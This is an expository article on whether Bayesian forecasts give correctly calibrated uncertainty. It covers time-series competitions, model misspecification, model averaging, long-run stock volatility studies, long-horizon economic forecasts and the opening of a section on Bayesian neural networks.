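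The average spread was 7.5 hectopascals (hPa) for the Bayesian forecasts, 14% wider than the regression's 6.6 hPa. Theory predicts much of this difference. The regression has two coefficients and 19 observations, so by the formula for training residuals its spread should have been about √(21/17), or 1.11, times as large as it was.

The regression gave the observed value a higher density in most winters, because most winters were close to average and its narrower distribution was then an advantage. The Bayesian forecasts did better when the outcome was far from the average or from the forecast. Those few winters decided the comparison:

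| Forecast | Average log score (bits, lower is better) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of past winters | 5.46 | 0.62 |
| Regression | 5.24 | 0.62 |
| Bayesian | 5.02 | 0.41 |

The difference of 0.22 bits means the Bayesian forecasts typically gave the outcome about 16% more density. This is weak evidence for widening, because there were only 20 winters and the standard errors are larger than the difference. The centres of the Bayesian forecasts also varied less across winters, with a standard deviation of 3.0 hPa compared with 5.1 hPa for the regression. Siegert and colleagues credit both the widening and the less variable centres for the better score, but their comparison does not separate the two effects.

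The centres varied less partly because of the prior. The ensemble mean and the observations had a correlation of 0.62 over the 20 winters, but the prior was centred on about 0.4, and the posterior mean was 0.42. Siegert and colleagues first tried uniform distributions for the parameters, which seemed neutral but implied that correlations close to +1 or −1 were especially likely. That makes no sense for a seasonal forecast, so they chose this prior instead. Simulating observable quantities from a prior before using it is an easy way to catch such problems.

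In the same study, when Siegert and colleagues drew only parameters, the 95% interval for the system's underlying correlation ran from 0.19 to 0.68. When they also simulated the noise in new sets of 20 winters, the interval for the measured correlation ran from −0.09 to 0.79. Anyone who used the first interval to judge the next 20 winters would be overconfident, and might conclude that a sound forecasting system had failed.

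## How much of the gap comes from uncertain parameters, and how much from a wrong model?

A posterior predictive distribution is calibrated only if its model is right, and nobody knows the process that generates a real series of sales or prices. In R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow*, the statistician Rob Hyndman lists four sources of uncertainty in a time series forecast:

- the random error term
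- the parameter estimates
- the choice of model for the past data
- whether the process behind the past data continues into the future

Hyndman says that forecasters generally allow only for random error. Averaging forecasts over a posterior for one model's parameters adds the uncertainty in the parameter estimates. It leaves out uncertainty about which model is right and whether that model will hold throughout the forecast, because every parameter value in the average belongs to the same model and assumes that it keeps holding.

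Chatfield also attributes overconfident forecasts to heavy-tailed or asymmetric errors and to dependence on other variables. For example, a shop that predicts ice cream sales from temperature has to forecast the temperature too. A Bayesian forecast can allow for both problems, but only if the forecaster builds them into the model. Chatfield expects that parameter uncertainty usually matters less than doubt about the model's structure.

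### Coverage on real series

The M competitions are forecasting contests in which entrants predict held-back values of many time series. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* examined the 1,001 series of the first contest. For the great majority of series, horizons and methods, the share of observations outside the intervals was close to the theoretical figure on the data used for fitting, but much higher for forecasts.

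Hyndman reports that in his 2002 study, nominal 95% intervals from exponential smoothing covered between 71% and 87% of held-out values. If the errors were Gaussian, the forecast standard deviations were between 54% and 77% of the correct size.

*Forecast Combination* (2016), a post on the statistics blog Free Range Stats, tested automatically selected exponential smoothing and ARIMA models on 3,003 series from the third contest, M3. It also tested a hybrid interval that runs from the lower of the two models' lower limits to the higher of their upper limits.

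| Method | Coverage of 80% interval | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 75% | 90% |
| ARIMA | 74% | 88% |
| Widest range of both | 83% | 94% |

Drawing the noise from past residuals instead of a Gaussian lowered every figure by two to four points, so the Gaussian assumption probably explains little of the shortfall.

The same test found better coverage for longer forecasts, but it did not measure how coverage changes with the horizon within a series, so it is not evidence against the gap growing with the horizon. The post compared whole series, and the forecast length in M3 depends on the type of data (six steps for yearly series and 18 for monthly ones). Yearly series are usually much shorter, so their parameters are less certain, which may explain their worse coverage.

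The fourth contest, M4, had 100,000 series and asked for 95% intervals as well as point forecasts. *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020) reports that 18 of the more than 50 valid submissions included intervals. The University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions* reports that the two most accurate methods also had correct intervals, and that the organisers knew of no earlier method that had done this.

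One of the two, the runner-up, simply averaged the 95% limits of three basic methods, according to *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2019). These were the naïve method, its seasonal version and the theta method, which extrapolates a weakened trend. The naïve methods ignore patterns that a better model would capture, so their past errors are large and their intervals are probably wide enough to absorb some of the model error.

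*Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) gives clearer evidence that parameter uncertainty doesn't explain the whole gap. Their interval formula, revised after the contest, allows for parameter uncertainty and uses Student's t-distribution, but they still had to increase the spread by an amount tuned on held-back data. With this increase, coverage differed from 95% by an average of half a percentage point.

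Castle and colleagues then applied the formula to series simulated to resemble the yearly M4 data, and the intervals were slightly too wide. Real series therefore seem to need more widening than a fairly realistic simulation does. The simulation already included sudden shocks in about 1% of years, each more than five times the usual noise. A six-year forecast has about a 6% chance of including at least one such shock, so shocks alone could account for most of the 5% of misses that a 95% interval allows.

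### How much a posterior recovers when the model is right

On real series, all the sources of error are mixed together, but the Holt-Winters simulation by Snyder and colleagues isolates one problem from Chatfield's list, parameter uncertainty.

The simulated series started at a level of 100 with growth of 2 per period. The researchers varied the length of the record, the size of the seasonal swing (0 or 30), the standard deviation of the noise (5 or 20) and the smoothing weights. The weight for the level was 0, 0.2 or 0.8. These settings gave 36 combinations for quarterly data and 24 for monthly data. The researchers repeated each combination ten times and made forecasts up to two years ahead.

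Besides the plug-in intervals, the study tested three other methods:

- **Heuristic:** a traditional textbook rule for Holt-Winters forecasts.
- **Linear approximation:** adds uncertainty about the smoothing weights, using the derivatives of the forecast, but treats the noise level as known.
- **Bayesian simulation:** draws a noise level, then smoothing weights, and then simulates future values, using 1,000 parameter draws per forecast. The weights come from a Gaussian centred on the fitted values, with negative draws set to zero.

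The table shows average coverage as a percentage of nominal coverage, so 100 is the target.

| Method | 16 quarters | 36 quarters | 72 quarters | 36 months | 72 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | 65 | 81 | 90 | 41 | 76 |
| Plug-in | 68 | 83 | 92 | 76 | 90 |
| Linear approximation | 84 | 89 | 95 | 83 | 93 |
| Bayesian simulation | 89 | 91 | 95 | 96 | 95 |

The Bayesian simulation recovered 21 of the 32 missing points with 16 quarters of data, and 20 of 24 with 36 months. With 72 quarters it recovered only three, but the shortfall was only eight points. The linear approximation recovered half of the shortfall with 16 quarters, so uncertainty about the smoothing weights was a large part of the problem.

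For quarterly series, coverage of the Bayesian intervals still fell with the horizon, from 97% of nominal at one quarter to 88% at eight. It was nine to twelve points above that of the plug-in intervals throughout. For monthly series, Bayesian coverage stayed between 95% and 97% of nominal at every horizon the study reports.

The averages make the Bayesian intervals look a little better than they were, because some that were far too wide offset others that were too narrow. With 36 months of data, half of the Bayesian intervals had 100% coverage, compared with 11% of the plug-in intervals.

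Some shortfall probably remained because the Bayesian simulation left out part of the parameter uncertainty. It varied only three of the model's nine fitted coefficients, the smoothing weights. It kept the starting level, growth rate and seasonal effects fixed at values estimated from the first three years. Snyder and colleagues found that these values hardly mattered unless the smoothing weights were close to zero, and that varying them made the calculations unstable.

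The coverage Hyndman measured, 71% to 87%, is 75% to 92% of nominal, which is within the plug-in range for quarterly data in the table. For short series, parameter uncertainty alone could therefore produce a shortfall this large, so we can't tell from a coverage figure on real data how much of the gap comes from a wrong model. For series with hundreds of observations, though, parameter uncertainty would usually be too small to explain the shortfall unless the horizon is also long.

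### Choosing the wrong model

Forecasters often choose a model using the same data they use to fit it. An ARIMA model has three orders to choose: how many past values it uses, how many times it differences the series (replaces each value with its change from the previous one), and how many past errors it uses. Free Range Stats' *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) simulated 10,000 series in which all three orders were 1, each with 90 observations for fitting and ten for testing.

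When the software was given the correct orders, its 80% and 95% intervals had coverage only slightly below those levels. When it chose the orders itself, coverage was noticeably lower, and the gap grew with the forecast horizon. According to the post, the choice of the number of differences probably matters most. This was an easy test, because the correct model was among the candidates and the process never changed.

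Whether a model differences the series determines whether its forecast uncertainty levels off or keeps growing with the horizon. The earlier AR(1) process has a coefficient of 0.9 and noise with standard deviation 1. With 50 observations, the standard error of the estimated coefficient is about 0.06, so the data may not rule out a coefficient of 1, which is a random walk. At 50 steps ahead, the forecast standard deviation is 2.3 for the AR(1) model and 7.1 for the random walk.

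Chatfield describes a real case in which two models fitted the same series plausibly, but the one whose uncertainty kept growing had much wider and more realistic intervals. The difference in width was much larger than any effect of parameter uncertainty.

Whether uncertainty counts as parameter or model uncertainty depends partly on how the forecaster writes the model. A posterior that allows any coefficient up to 1 will include some of the doubt about whether the series follows the AR(1) process or the random walk. If the forecaster instead uses a test to pick one, the forecast leaves out that doubt.

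Chatfield also summarises statistician David Draper's 1995 analysis of ten econometric models that forecast the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. The forecasts often differed greatly, and none of the ten intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that only about 20% of the total predictive variance came from uncertainty about the future within the selected model. If the full distribution were Gaussian and correct, a 95% interval based on only that 20% of the variance would cover about 62% of outcomes.

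### A drift that wanders

The random walk with drift shows why a longer record doesn't fix a wrong model. Suppose monthly changes in sales have noise of standard deviation σ, as before, but the drift also changes each month by an independent Gaussian amount with standard deviation 0.05σ. The forecaster assumes a constant drift, estimates it as the average of n = 50 past changes, and forecasts h = 50 months ahead.

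The variance of the forecast error has four parts, in units of σ²:

- Future noise adds h = 50.
- Past noise makes the estimated drift wrong, which adds h²/n = 50.
- Future changes in the drift add 0.05² × (1² + 2² + … + h²) = 107. A change in the first future month affects all 50 months, while a change in the last affects only one.
- Past changes in the drift add 0.05² × h²(n − 1)(2n − 1)/(6n) = 101, because the average past drift differs from the current one.

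The plug-in variance is 50. The Bayesian forecast with a constant drift adds the error from past noise, which brings the variance to 100. Future changes in the drift raise the true variance to at least 207, and past changes bring it to 308. The Bayesian correction therefore adds only 50 of the 258 units missing from the plug-in variance.

| Past months | Plug-in variance | Bayesian variance, constant drift | Actual error variance | Coverage of Bayesian 95% interval |
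|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 308 | 74% |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 388 | 61% |
| 200 | 50 | 63 | 583 | 48% |

More data makes the forecaster more certain of the average past drift, so the Bayesian variance shrinks towards the plug-in value. But the future drift differs from the average past drift, and the difference grows as the average includes older data. In this case, more data makes the forecast less accurate while its predicted spread gets smaller.

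Lee and Scholtes (2013) point out in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited* that if the model is wrong, intervals computed from its formulas are invalid no matter how long the record is. So are bootstrap intervals that rely on the model.

The forecaster would have trouble noticing the problem. With 50 months of data, the changing drift increases the standard deviation of the past changes by only about 1%. One month ahead, the Bayesian spread is only 2% too small.

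### Letting the parameters drift

The direct remedy is to model the changing drift. If the forecaster knows that the drift moves by 0.05σ a month, the best forecast gives more weight to recent months, and its variance is 281 with 50 months of data and 279 with 200. With 50 months, its typical error is only about 5% smaller than that of a forecast that assumes constant drift, so the main gain is a correct spread.

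In practice, the forecaster has to estimate how fast the drift moves. With 50 months of data, the stated variance would be 150 if they assumed half the true rate and 717 if they assumed double. Fifty noisy observations are barely enough to distinguish these cases, so the prior for the rate largely determines the long-range spread.

A drift that changes a little each month also can't represent a sudden break. Castle and colleagues found that the M4 series mostly had stable growth rates with occasional large shocks. They recommend including forecasts that adjust quickly after a break, but these are noisier when nothing has changed. Chatfield thinks no method of calculating intervals is likely to succeed after a sudden change in the underlying structure.

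### Averaging over models

Bayesian model averaging extends the posterior from parameters to models. Each model Mₖ gets a prior probability, the data update it, and the forecast is

p(y | data) = Σₖ p(Mₖ | data) p(y | Mₖ, data)

As with parameters, the variance of the combined forecast is the average of the models' variances plus the variance of their means. Suppose the AR(1) process and the random walk above are equally probable and the latest value equals the long-run average, so their means are the same. The spread of the combined forecast at 50 steps is then 5.3, compared with 2.3 and 7.1 for the separate models. Combining the models protects the forecaster against choosing the wrong one, but the forecast is still too narrow if the random walk is correct.

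*Exploring the sources of uncertainty* (Petropoulos, Hyndman and Bergmeir, 2018) investigated why refitting exponential smoothing to many resampled copies of a series improves its forecasts. According to Wang and colleagues, the paper found that dealing with model uncertainty alone significantly improved the forecasts.

One limit of model averaging is that the weights usually concentrate on a single model as data accumulate, even if every model is wrong. If one model's log score is better by 0.02 nats per observation and the priors are equal, the odds in its favour are about 2.7 to 1 after 50 observations and about 22,000 to 1 after 500. The averaged forecast is then almost identical to that model's forecast.

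Model averaging is also limited by the candidate models. In the wandering-drift example, the plug-in and constant-drift Bayesian forecasts have the same centre and variances of 50 and 100, so no weighted average of the two can have a variance above 100. The correct variance is 308.

Many forecasters average interval limits instead of distributions, which leaves out the disagreement between models. For example, if two models give 95% intervals of 70 to 110 and 90 to 130, the average interval is 80 to 120, no wider than either. If both forecasts are Gaussian, an equal mixture of them has a 95% interval of about 73 to 127. The narrower interval can still be right if the models' errors partly cancel.

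Wang and colleagues averaged the interval limits from eight standard methods on the yearly, quarterly and monthly M4 series. A simple average did not generally improve the interval score. They then used 80,000 simulated series to learn how features such as trend and seasonality affect each method's score, and weighted the methods accordingly. The weighted intervals scored better than each method and the simple average at every level from 80% to 99%. Wang and colleagues advise caution in comparing these results with the contest entries, because the team had access to the test data.

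### Stacking

Stacking chooses the weights by how well the combined forecast predicts data that the models have not seen. With the log score, the weights wₖ maximise

Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ pₖ(yᵢ)

where pₖ(yᵢ) is the density that model k gave to held-out outcome yᵢ, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Unlike posterior model probabilities, these weights can stay spread over several models as data accumulate, because a mixture may predict better than its best member. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) notes that no single model consistently wins across datasets and tasks, which is a good reason to combine them.

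Stacking needs held-out outcomes at the horizon of interest, and few independent ones exist at long horizons. Weights chosen on one-step forecasts would be a poor substitute, because in the wandering-drift example the constant-drift forecast is almost perfect one month ahead. Stacking also has the same variance ceiling of 100 in that example, because it only reweights the candidates.

### Tempered posteriors

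A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power τ below 1, so the data count for less and the parameters stay more uncertain. In the drift example, the Bayesian variance becomes h + h²/(τn). With n = 50, setting τ = 0.19 would give the right variance at 50 months.

The same τ would make the spread 9% too large at a horizon of ten months and 15% too small at 100 months, because the changing drift adds variance roughly in proportion to h³, while tempering adds it in proportion to h². The right τ also depends on the length of the record, and would be about 0.02 with 200 past months.

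Tempering widens only the parameter term, so it can't make up for missing noise without making the parameters implausibly uncertain. McLatchie and colleagues also proved that, with a fixed τ, the effect of tempering at any given horizon disappears as data accumulate. A forecaster could use held-out errors to choose a separate τ for each horizon and record length, but those errors would then determine the spread, and the posterior would contribute little.

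## Do Bayesian forecasts hold up decades ahead?

At horizons of several decades, there are too few separate outcomes to correct the forecast's spread with held-out errors, so its width depends heavily on the model and the prior. Economists, for example, have argued at length about whether stocks are riskier or safer, per year, when held for 30 years instead of one, and more than 200 years of data have not settled the question.

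### Five sources of long-run stock risk

If each year's return were independent and investors knew the average return, the variance of an h-year return divided by h would be the same at every horizon. Pástor and Stambaugh (2012), in *Are Stocks Really Less Volatile in the Long Run?*, studied US stock returns after inflation from 1802 to 2007 and found that the variance per year of 30-year returns was only 0.28 times that of one-year returns. The usual explanation is mean reversion, a tendency for good years to follow bad ones, which is a common argument for young savers to hold mostly stocks.

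Pástor and Stambaugh argue that the historical variance is the wrong number for an investor, because it leaves out what the investor does not know. In their model, the return in each year is an expected return μ plus an unexpected part u, and μ itself drifts around a long-run average m:

rₜ₊₁ = μₜ + uₜ₊₁

μₜ₊₁ = (1 − β)m + βμₜ + wₜ₊₁

Nobody observes μ directly. The parameter β controls how long changes in expected returns last, and ρ is the correlation between u and w. A negative ρ produces mean reversion, because a bad year then tends to raise the returns expected afterwards. The variance of the h-year return is the sum of five components:

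- Unexpected returns (u) add the same variance per year at every horizon.
- Mean reversion subtracts variance.
- Future expected returns add variance because μ will keep changing.
- Today's expected return adds variance because dividend yields and other predictors reveal it only roughly.
- Estimation risk is doubt about the parameters. It includes the error in m, which accumulates like the error in a random walk's drift.

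An investor who knew the parameters and today's μ would face only unexpected returns, mean reversion and changes in future expected returns. The variance per year would then be

σᵤ² [1 + 2dρA(h) + d²B(h)]

where σᵤ² is the variance of u. The factors A(h) and B(h) are both zero at one year and rise towards 1, with A rising faster. The strength of the changes in expected returns is d = s/(1 − β), where s is the standard deviation of w divided by that of u. Mean reversion therefore acts sooner, and uncertainty about future expected returns catches up later.

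Pástor and Stambaugh calculated all five components from a Bayesian posterior based on the full 206 years. The variance per year was about 45% higher at 30 years than at one year, and about 80% higher at 50 years. Uncertainty about a constant average return would explain only part of this increase, because if returns were independent, the drift formula would raise the variance per year by a fraction h/n, or 15% at 30 years and 24% at 50. At 30 years, mean reversion subtracted more than the total forecast variance, but uncertainty about future expected returns added back nearly as much. Estimation risk was about two-thirds as large as the unexpected-return component, and uncertainty about today's expected return made up almost a quarter of the total.

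These differences would matter to savers. Pástor and Stambaugh considered an investor who commits in advance to a 30-year schedule of stock holdings and adds no further savings. If the investor ignores parameter uncertainty, the best schedule starts at about 85% in stocks and ends at 30% to 40%, much like many retirement funds. If the investor accounts for it, the best schedule starts at 57% and ends at 7%.

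### Why earlier Bayesian studies disagreed

Stambaugh (1999) averaged over parameters to forecast returns up to 20 years ahead, and Barberis (2000) did the same up to 10 years ahead. Both found that parameter uncertainty made long-horizon returns riskier than they appeared from plug-in estimates, but still less risky per year than short-horizon returns.

Pástor and Stambaugh trace the disagreement largely to the assumption that the predictors are perfect. In the earlier models, anyone who knew the regression coefficients could calculate the expected return exactly from variables such as the dividend yield. Pástor and Stambaugh compared results with and without a hidden predictor, using quarterly data from 1952 onwards, the same starting year as the earlier studies. The variance per year at 50 years was 0.6 times the short-run variance with perfect predictors and 1.3 to 1.4 times with the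 hidden predictor.

Even a weak hidden predictor could have this effect. In the 206-year annual data, under the more cautious of two priors, the posterior made it unlikely that the hidden predictor explained more than an additional 2% of the variance of annual returns. A small change in the expected return matters over decades because it affects every year in which it persists. The choice of data also mattered, since the 50-year ratio in the annual data was just under 1.2 even with perfect predictors.

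Pástor and Stambaugh also cite surveys in which US finance chiefs gave 80% intervals for stock returns over the next year and the next ten years. The answers implied that the variance per year was at least twice as high over ten years as over one. This is weak support, because one-year intervals that are too narrow would produce the same pattern.

### When the prior decides the width

The most likely values in Pástor and Stambaugh's posterior were about 0.9 for β, about −0.9 for ρ, and about 10% for the predictable share of the variance of annual returns. Plugging these values into the formula gives a variance per year at 30 years of 0.35 times the one-year variance, compared with 1.45 times for the Bayesian forecast. The plug-in forecast's standard deviation is therefore about half the Bayesian one.

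Part of the difference comes from estimation risk and uncertainty about today's expected return. The rest arises because the formula gives much higher variances at parameter values that are less likely but still plausible. The table shows the formula's variance per year at 30 years, divided by the one-year variance, for several values of β and ρ. In every case, s is fixed at 0.145, the value implied by the most likely estimates.

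| β | ρ = −0.9 | ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.97 |
| 0.97 | 1.42 | 2.72 |

With β = 0.90, half of a change in expected returns fades after about seven years, and with β = 0.97 this takes about 23 years. These cases are hard to tell apart because much larger yearly noise hides the expected return. Pástor and Stambaugh's posterior gave a 76% probability that the true variance per year is lower at 30 years than at one year, even though their predictive variance per year was higher at 30 years. Both can hold because the predictive variance averages over all the plausible cases, and those with high variance raise the average.

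Carvalho, Lopes and McCulloch (2015), in *On the Long Run Volatility of Stocks*, applied a similar model to the same period, at first without predictors, and reached the opposite conclusion. They tried two priors that ruled out positive values of ρ. The "weak" prior spread ρ almost evenly between −1 and 0, and the "strong" prior concentrated it around −0.8. Under both, the variance per year fell until a horizon of about 30 years and then rose slowly, but at 50 years it was still below the one-year figure. When they set ρ to zero, the variance per year rose with the horizon, much as it would for independent returns.

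Carvalho and colleagues found that the data contained very little information about β. When they fixed β at different values under the weak prior, long-run variance was lower than short-run variance for β between about 0.1 and 0.93, and higher for β above about 0.94. Their posterior had little support for β above 0.9, so they regard the higher values as unusual beliefs. In their example, an investor with the strong prior and a 30-year horizon would hold more than 70% in stocks, while one who believed that β was 0.945 would hold a little less than 50%.

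The result came from the data as well as the prior. When Carvalho and colleagues randomly reordered the yearly returns, which removes any mean reversion, the posterior for ρ moved close to zero in the example they show. The order of the actual returns therefore contains some evidence of mean reversion. They also reran their model with priors from Pástor and Stambaugh's papers, and the variance per year still fell with the horizon whenever the prior pushed ρ below zero. Pástor and Stambaugh's main prior also made a negative ρ very likely, so the sign of ρ alone does not explain the disagreement. The two teams' models and priors differ in how much and for how long expected returns can vary, and the table shows how much that matters.

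The published version, Carvalho, Lopes and McCulloch (2018), concludes more cautiously that US stocks are less volatile in the long run "under plausible prior specifications". It also extends the analysis to several international indices.

*When Are Stocks Less Volatile in the Long Run?* (Jondeau, Zhang and Zhu, 2020) reversed Pástor and Stambaugh's conclusion by using a different kind of prior information. It required the equity premium, the expected return on stocks above the riskless rate, never to be negative. With this restriction on the predictive regressions, stocks were less volatile in the long run even after accounting for estimation risk. The restriction is reasonable, since investors who dislike risk would not want to hold stocks they expected to earn less than a safe asset. But it also rules out a wide range of negative values that Carvalho and colleagues' forecasts allowed.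 Their 95% interval for the equity premium 30 years ahead ran from −3% to 15% under a weak prior, and from −6.5% to 19% with β fixed at 0.945.

Calibration checks cannot settle the dispute, because 206 years contain only about four separate 50-year periods. Pástor and Stambaugh acknowledge that other priors or modelling choices might reverse their result. Their seven combinations of priors gave 50-year variance ratios from 1.45 to 1.96, but other reasonable priors give ratios below 1. It would be better to report the range of results under several defensible priors, including some chosen by people who expect a different answer.

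Pástor and Stambaugh also assume that the parameters were constant for two centuries. Carvalho and colleagues let the variances and covariances change over time, and still found stocks less volatile in the long run. They cite a 2011 paper by Pettenuzzo and Timmermann that allowed for structural breaks and found that possible future breaks made long-run returns considerably riskier.

### Forecasting from a few slow cycles

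A long-range forecaster can also avoid modelling year-to-year movements. *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (Müller and Watson, 2016) uses only the slow movements in past data to forecast the average of a series over the next h periods, such as average economic growth over 25 years. The method first multiplies the series by cosine waves of different speeds and averages each product over the record. The jth wave completes j half-cycles over the record, and the average for that wave, Xⱼ, measures how strongly the data move at that speed. Müller and Watson keep only the first 12 waves. With 65 years of data, the fastest of these takes about 11 years to complete a cycle.

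Each Xⱼ is a weighted average of many observations, so the central limit theorem makes the 12 numbers and the future average approximately Gaussian together, even if the individual observations are not. If the forecaster knows how persistent the series is, the predictive distribution is a Student's t-distribution with 12 degrees of freedom. For a series whose shocks fade quickly, the interval is

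x̄ ± t × s_L × √(1/n + 1/h)

where x̄ is the past average, t is the multiplier from the t-distribution, and s_L² is n times the average of the 12 squared values Xⱼ. This is the earlier formula for forecasting an average, except that s_L measures the variability of slow movements instead of the year-to-year noise. It will be larger if good and bad years tend to come in runs.

Using only 12 numbers discards little useful information. In the quickly fading case, using every wave would shorten a 90% interval by only about 6%. Müller and Watson think this gain is too small to justify assuming that fast movements carry information about slow ones.

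The forecaster usually doesn't know the persistence, so Müller and Watson take a Bayesian average over its possible values. They measure persistence with a number d. At d = 0 shocks fade quickly, at d = 1 the series behaves like a random walk, and values in between describe shocks that fade very slowly. A negative d means that periods of slow growth tend to be followed by faster growth that makes up for them. They give d a uniform prior from −0.4 to 1.0, update it with the 12 numbers, and average the t-distributions for the different values of d, weighted by the posterior.

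In United States data from 1947 to 2014, allowing for uncertainty about d changed the forecast interval much more for inflation than for growth in output per person. For growth, values of d from −0.4 to 0.2 fitted about equally well. The Bayesian 67% interval for average growth from 2014 to 2039 was 1.3% to 2.6% a year, almost the same as the 1.4% to 2.5% obtained by assuming d = 0. Inflation was much more persistent, with a best-fitting d of 0.65. Its Bayesian 67% interval was 0.3% to 4.8%, compared with 2.3% to 4.8% for d = 0.

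The intervals have their stated coverage only on average over the prior, so Müller and Watson also calculated the worst case. When the forecast period is half as long as the record, the 67% intervals would cover only 55% of outcomes at the least favourable value of d, and the 90% intervals only 81%. They therefore constructed wider intervals with at least the stated coverage for every value of d and for a broader family of slow movements.

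Few economic series are long enough to test such forecasts, so Müller and Watson used daily financial data. They forecast the average of the next 130 days from the previous 260, the same ratio as forecasting about 32 years from 65 years of data. This gave 178 separate forecast periods for stock returns and 115 for interest rates. The table shows the coverage of nominal 90% intervals.

| Series | Assuming d = 0 | Bayesian average | Widened |
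|---|---|---|---|
| Stock returns | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Squared stock returns | 69% | 84% | 88% |
| Three-month Treasury bill rate | 24% | 73% | 85% |

The Bayesian average recovered most of the lost coverage for the interest rate, but it still missed 27% of outcomes instead of 10%. This test is useful because forecasts over horizons that are long relative to the record are hard to check any other way, but daily interest rates may not behave like decades of inflation or growth.

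### A test on 136 economic series

Lunsford and West tested long-range forecasts on 136 annual series, each roughly 150 years long. The series covered ten variables, including growth, inflation, interest rates and stock returns, with 7 to 18 countries for each variable. For each series they fitted six models to the first 48 years, forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward a year and repeated this. They did so with both a fixed 48-year window and a growing one.

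Three of the models were simple: independent values around a constant average, an AR(1) and a random walk. The other three used Müller and Watson's cosine waves, one with d fixed at 0, one with d fixed at 1, and one with a Bayesian average over eight values of d from −0.4 to 1. Lunsford and West checked 68% intervals, because testing 95% intervals would need more outcomes than the data contain.

The table shows the median coverage across series and, in brackets, the range that contains the middle half of the results. The 92 less persistent series include growth, inflation and stock returns. The 44 persistent series are short-term and long-term interest rates, real exchange rates and the share of output that goes to investment.

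| Series | Model | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less persistent | Independent values | 50% (39–66) | 42% (27–63) | 27% (13–59) |
| | AR(1) | 70% (61–80) | 66% (53–78) | 54% (28–80) |
| | Bayesian average | 73% (66–80) | 67% (55–77) | 58% (32–81) |
| | Random walk | 95% (90–97) | 98% (95–99) | 100% (98–100) |
| Persistent | Independent values | 13% (10–20) | 9% (6–12) | 4% (0–12) |
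| | AR(1) | 55% (45–65) | 40% (27–58) | 31% (24–50) |
| | Bayesian average | 56% (45–66) | 39% (27–56) | 33% (26–52) |
| | Random walk | 70% (58–77) | 72% (39–84) | 78% (44–89) |

Lunsford and West conclude that, up to 25 years ahead, the AR(1) and the Bayesian average are reasonably well calibrated for the less persistent series, and the random walk is reasonably well calibrated for the persistent ones. They find no well-calibrated model at 50 years.

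Allowing for parameter uncertainty can help little if the model is wrong. Intervals from the model of independent values allow for uncertainty about the average, yet they covered only half of the outcomes at ten years. The cosine method with d = 0 centres its intervals on the same value but sets their width from the slow movements in the data, and they covered 64%.

The Bayesian average did no better than the AR(1) overall. Median coverage was within four percentage points in every comparison. For the less persistent series, the Bayesian intervals were typically about a tenth wider, and the interval scores were almost the same. However, the AR(1) was more than a simple plug-in forecast. Lunsford and West allowed for uncertainty about its intercept, corrected the known bias in its estimated coefficient, and replaced the AR(1) with a random walk when the coefficient reached 1. These adjustments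 seem to have captured most of the benefit of the Bayesian average, so the similar results don't show that parameter uncertainty is unimportant.

For the persistent series, the AR(1) and the Bayesian average had clearly better interval scores than the model of independent values. At ten years, their scores were typically a little over half as high as that model's (lower is better). For the less persistent series, the three models scored almost the same, even though the model of independent values had poor coverage. One reason is that the score penalises misses lightly for a 68% interval, adding only 6.25 for an outcome one unit outside, compared with 40 for a 95% interval.

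For the persistent series, the prior probably explains why the Bayesian average covered only 39% of outcomes at 25 years. A random walk has d = 1, at the edge of the prior, and 48 years of data are too few to rule out lower values, so any weight on them narrows the forecast. At 25 years, the random walk's intervals were typically about 1.7 times as wide as the Bayesian ones. A forecaster who expects interest rates to wander without returning to a stable average should therefore give more prior weight to values near 1, instead of treating a uniform prior as neutral.

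The 50-year results are hard to interpret because each series contains at most two separate 50-year test periods. If a perfect model had only two independent outcomes per series, its coverage in each series could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the middle half of the results would run from 50% to 100%. The AR(1)'s range at 50 years, from 28% to 80%, is about as wide. Its median of 54% is too low, but the series share shocks such as wars and depressions, so the 184 sets of forecasts provide far less evidence than 184 independent sets would, and a perfectly calibrated forecast might look almost as bad in this test.

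## Do Bayesian neural networks and ensembles give calibrated spread?

Bayesian neural networks and ensembles usually give more spread to less accurate forecasts, but the amount of spread is often wrong. In tests from 2025 and 2026, it ranged from slightly too large to more than 40 times too small.

Part of the problem is that nobody can calculate a network's posterior exactly. The prior times the likelihood gives the posterior only up to a constant, and finding that constant requires an integral over all possible weights w. For a network with a million weights, even a grid of ten values per weight would have 10^1,000,000 points. Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids the integral but still has to visit every important region, and McAfee and Barnes (2025) note in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* that network posteriors are complex and have many peaks. Some peaks are harmless duplicates, because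 swapping two hidden units together with their connections leaves every prediction unchanged. A layer of 256 units has more than 10^506 such equivalent orderings. Other peaks give different forecasts, and a chain that starts near one may not reach the rest in a practical amount of time.

### How the approximations work

Most approximations collect a manageable number of weight settings and average their forecasts. They differ in how they find the settings.

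Sampling moves through the weights step by step. In the Langevin version, each step is

w_new = w + (ε/2) ∇log p(w | data) + √ε z

where ε is a small step size, z is standard Gaussian noise, and the gradient ∇ is the direction in which the log posterior rises fastest. Without the noise, the weights would climb to the nearest peak and stay there. With it, they wander around the peak and spend more time where the posterior is higher. The program saves a setting every so often. Each gradient needs a pass through all the training data, so large-scale versions estimate it from a random batch, which adds error.

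Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight. Training adjusts the mean and standard deviation of every Gaussian to maximise

E_q(log p(data | w)) − π KL(q ‖ prior)

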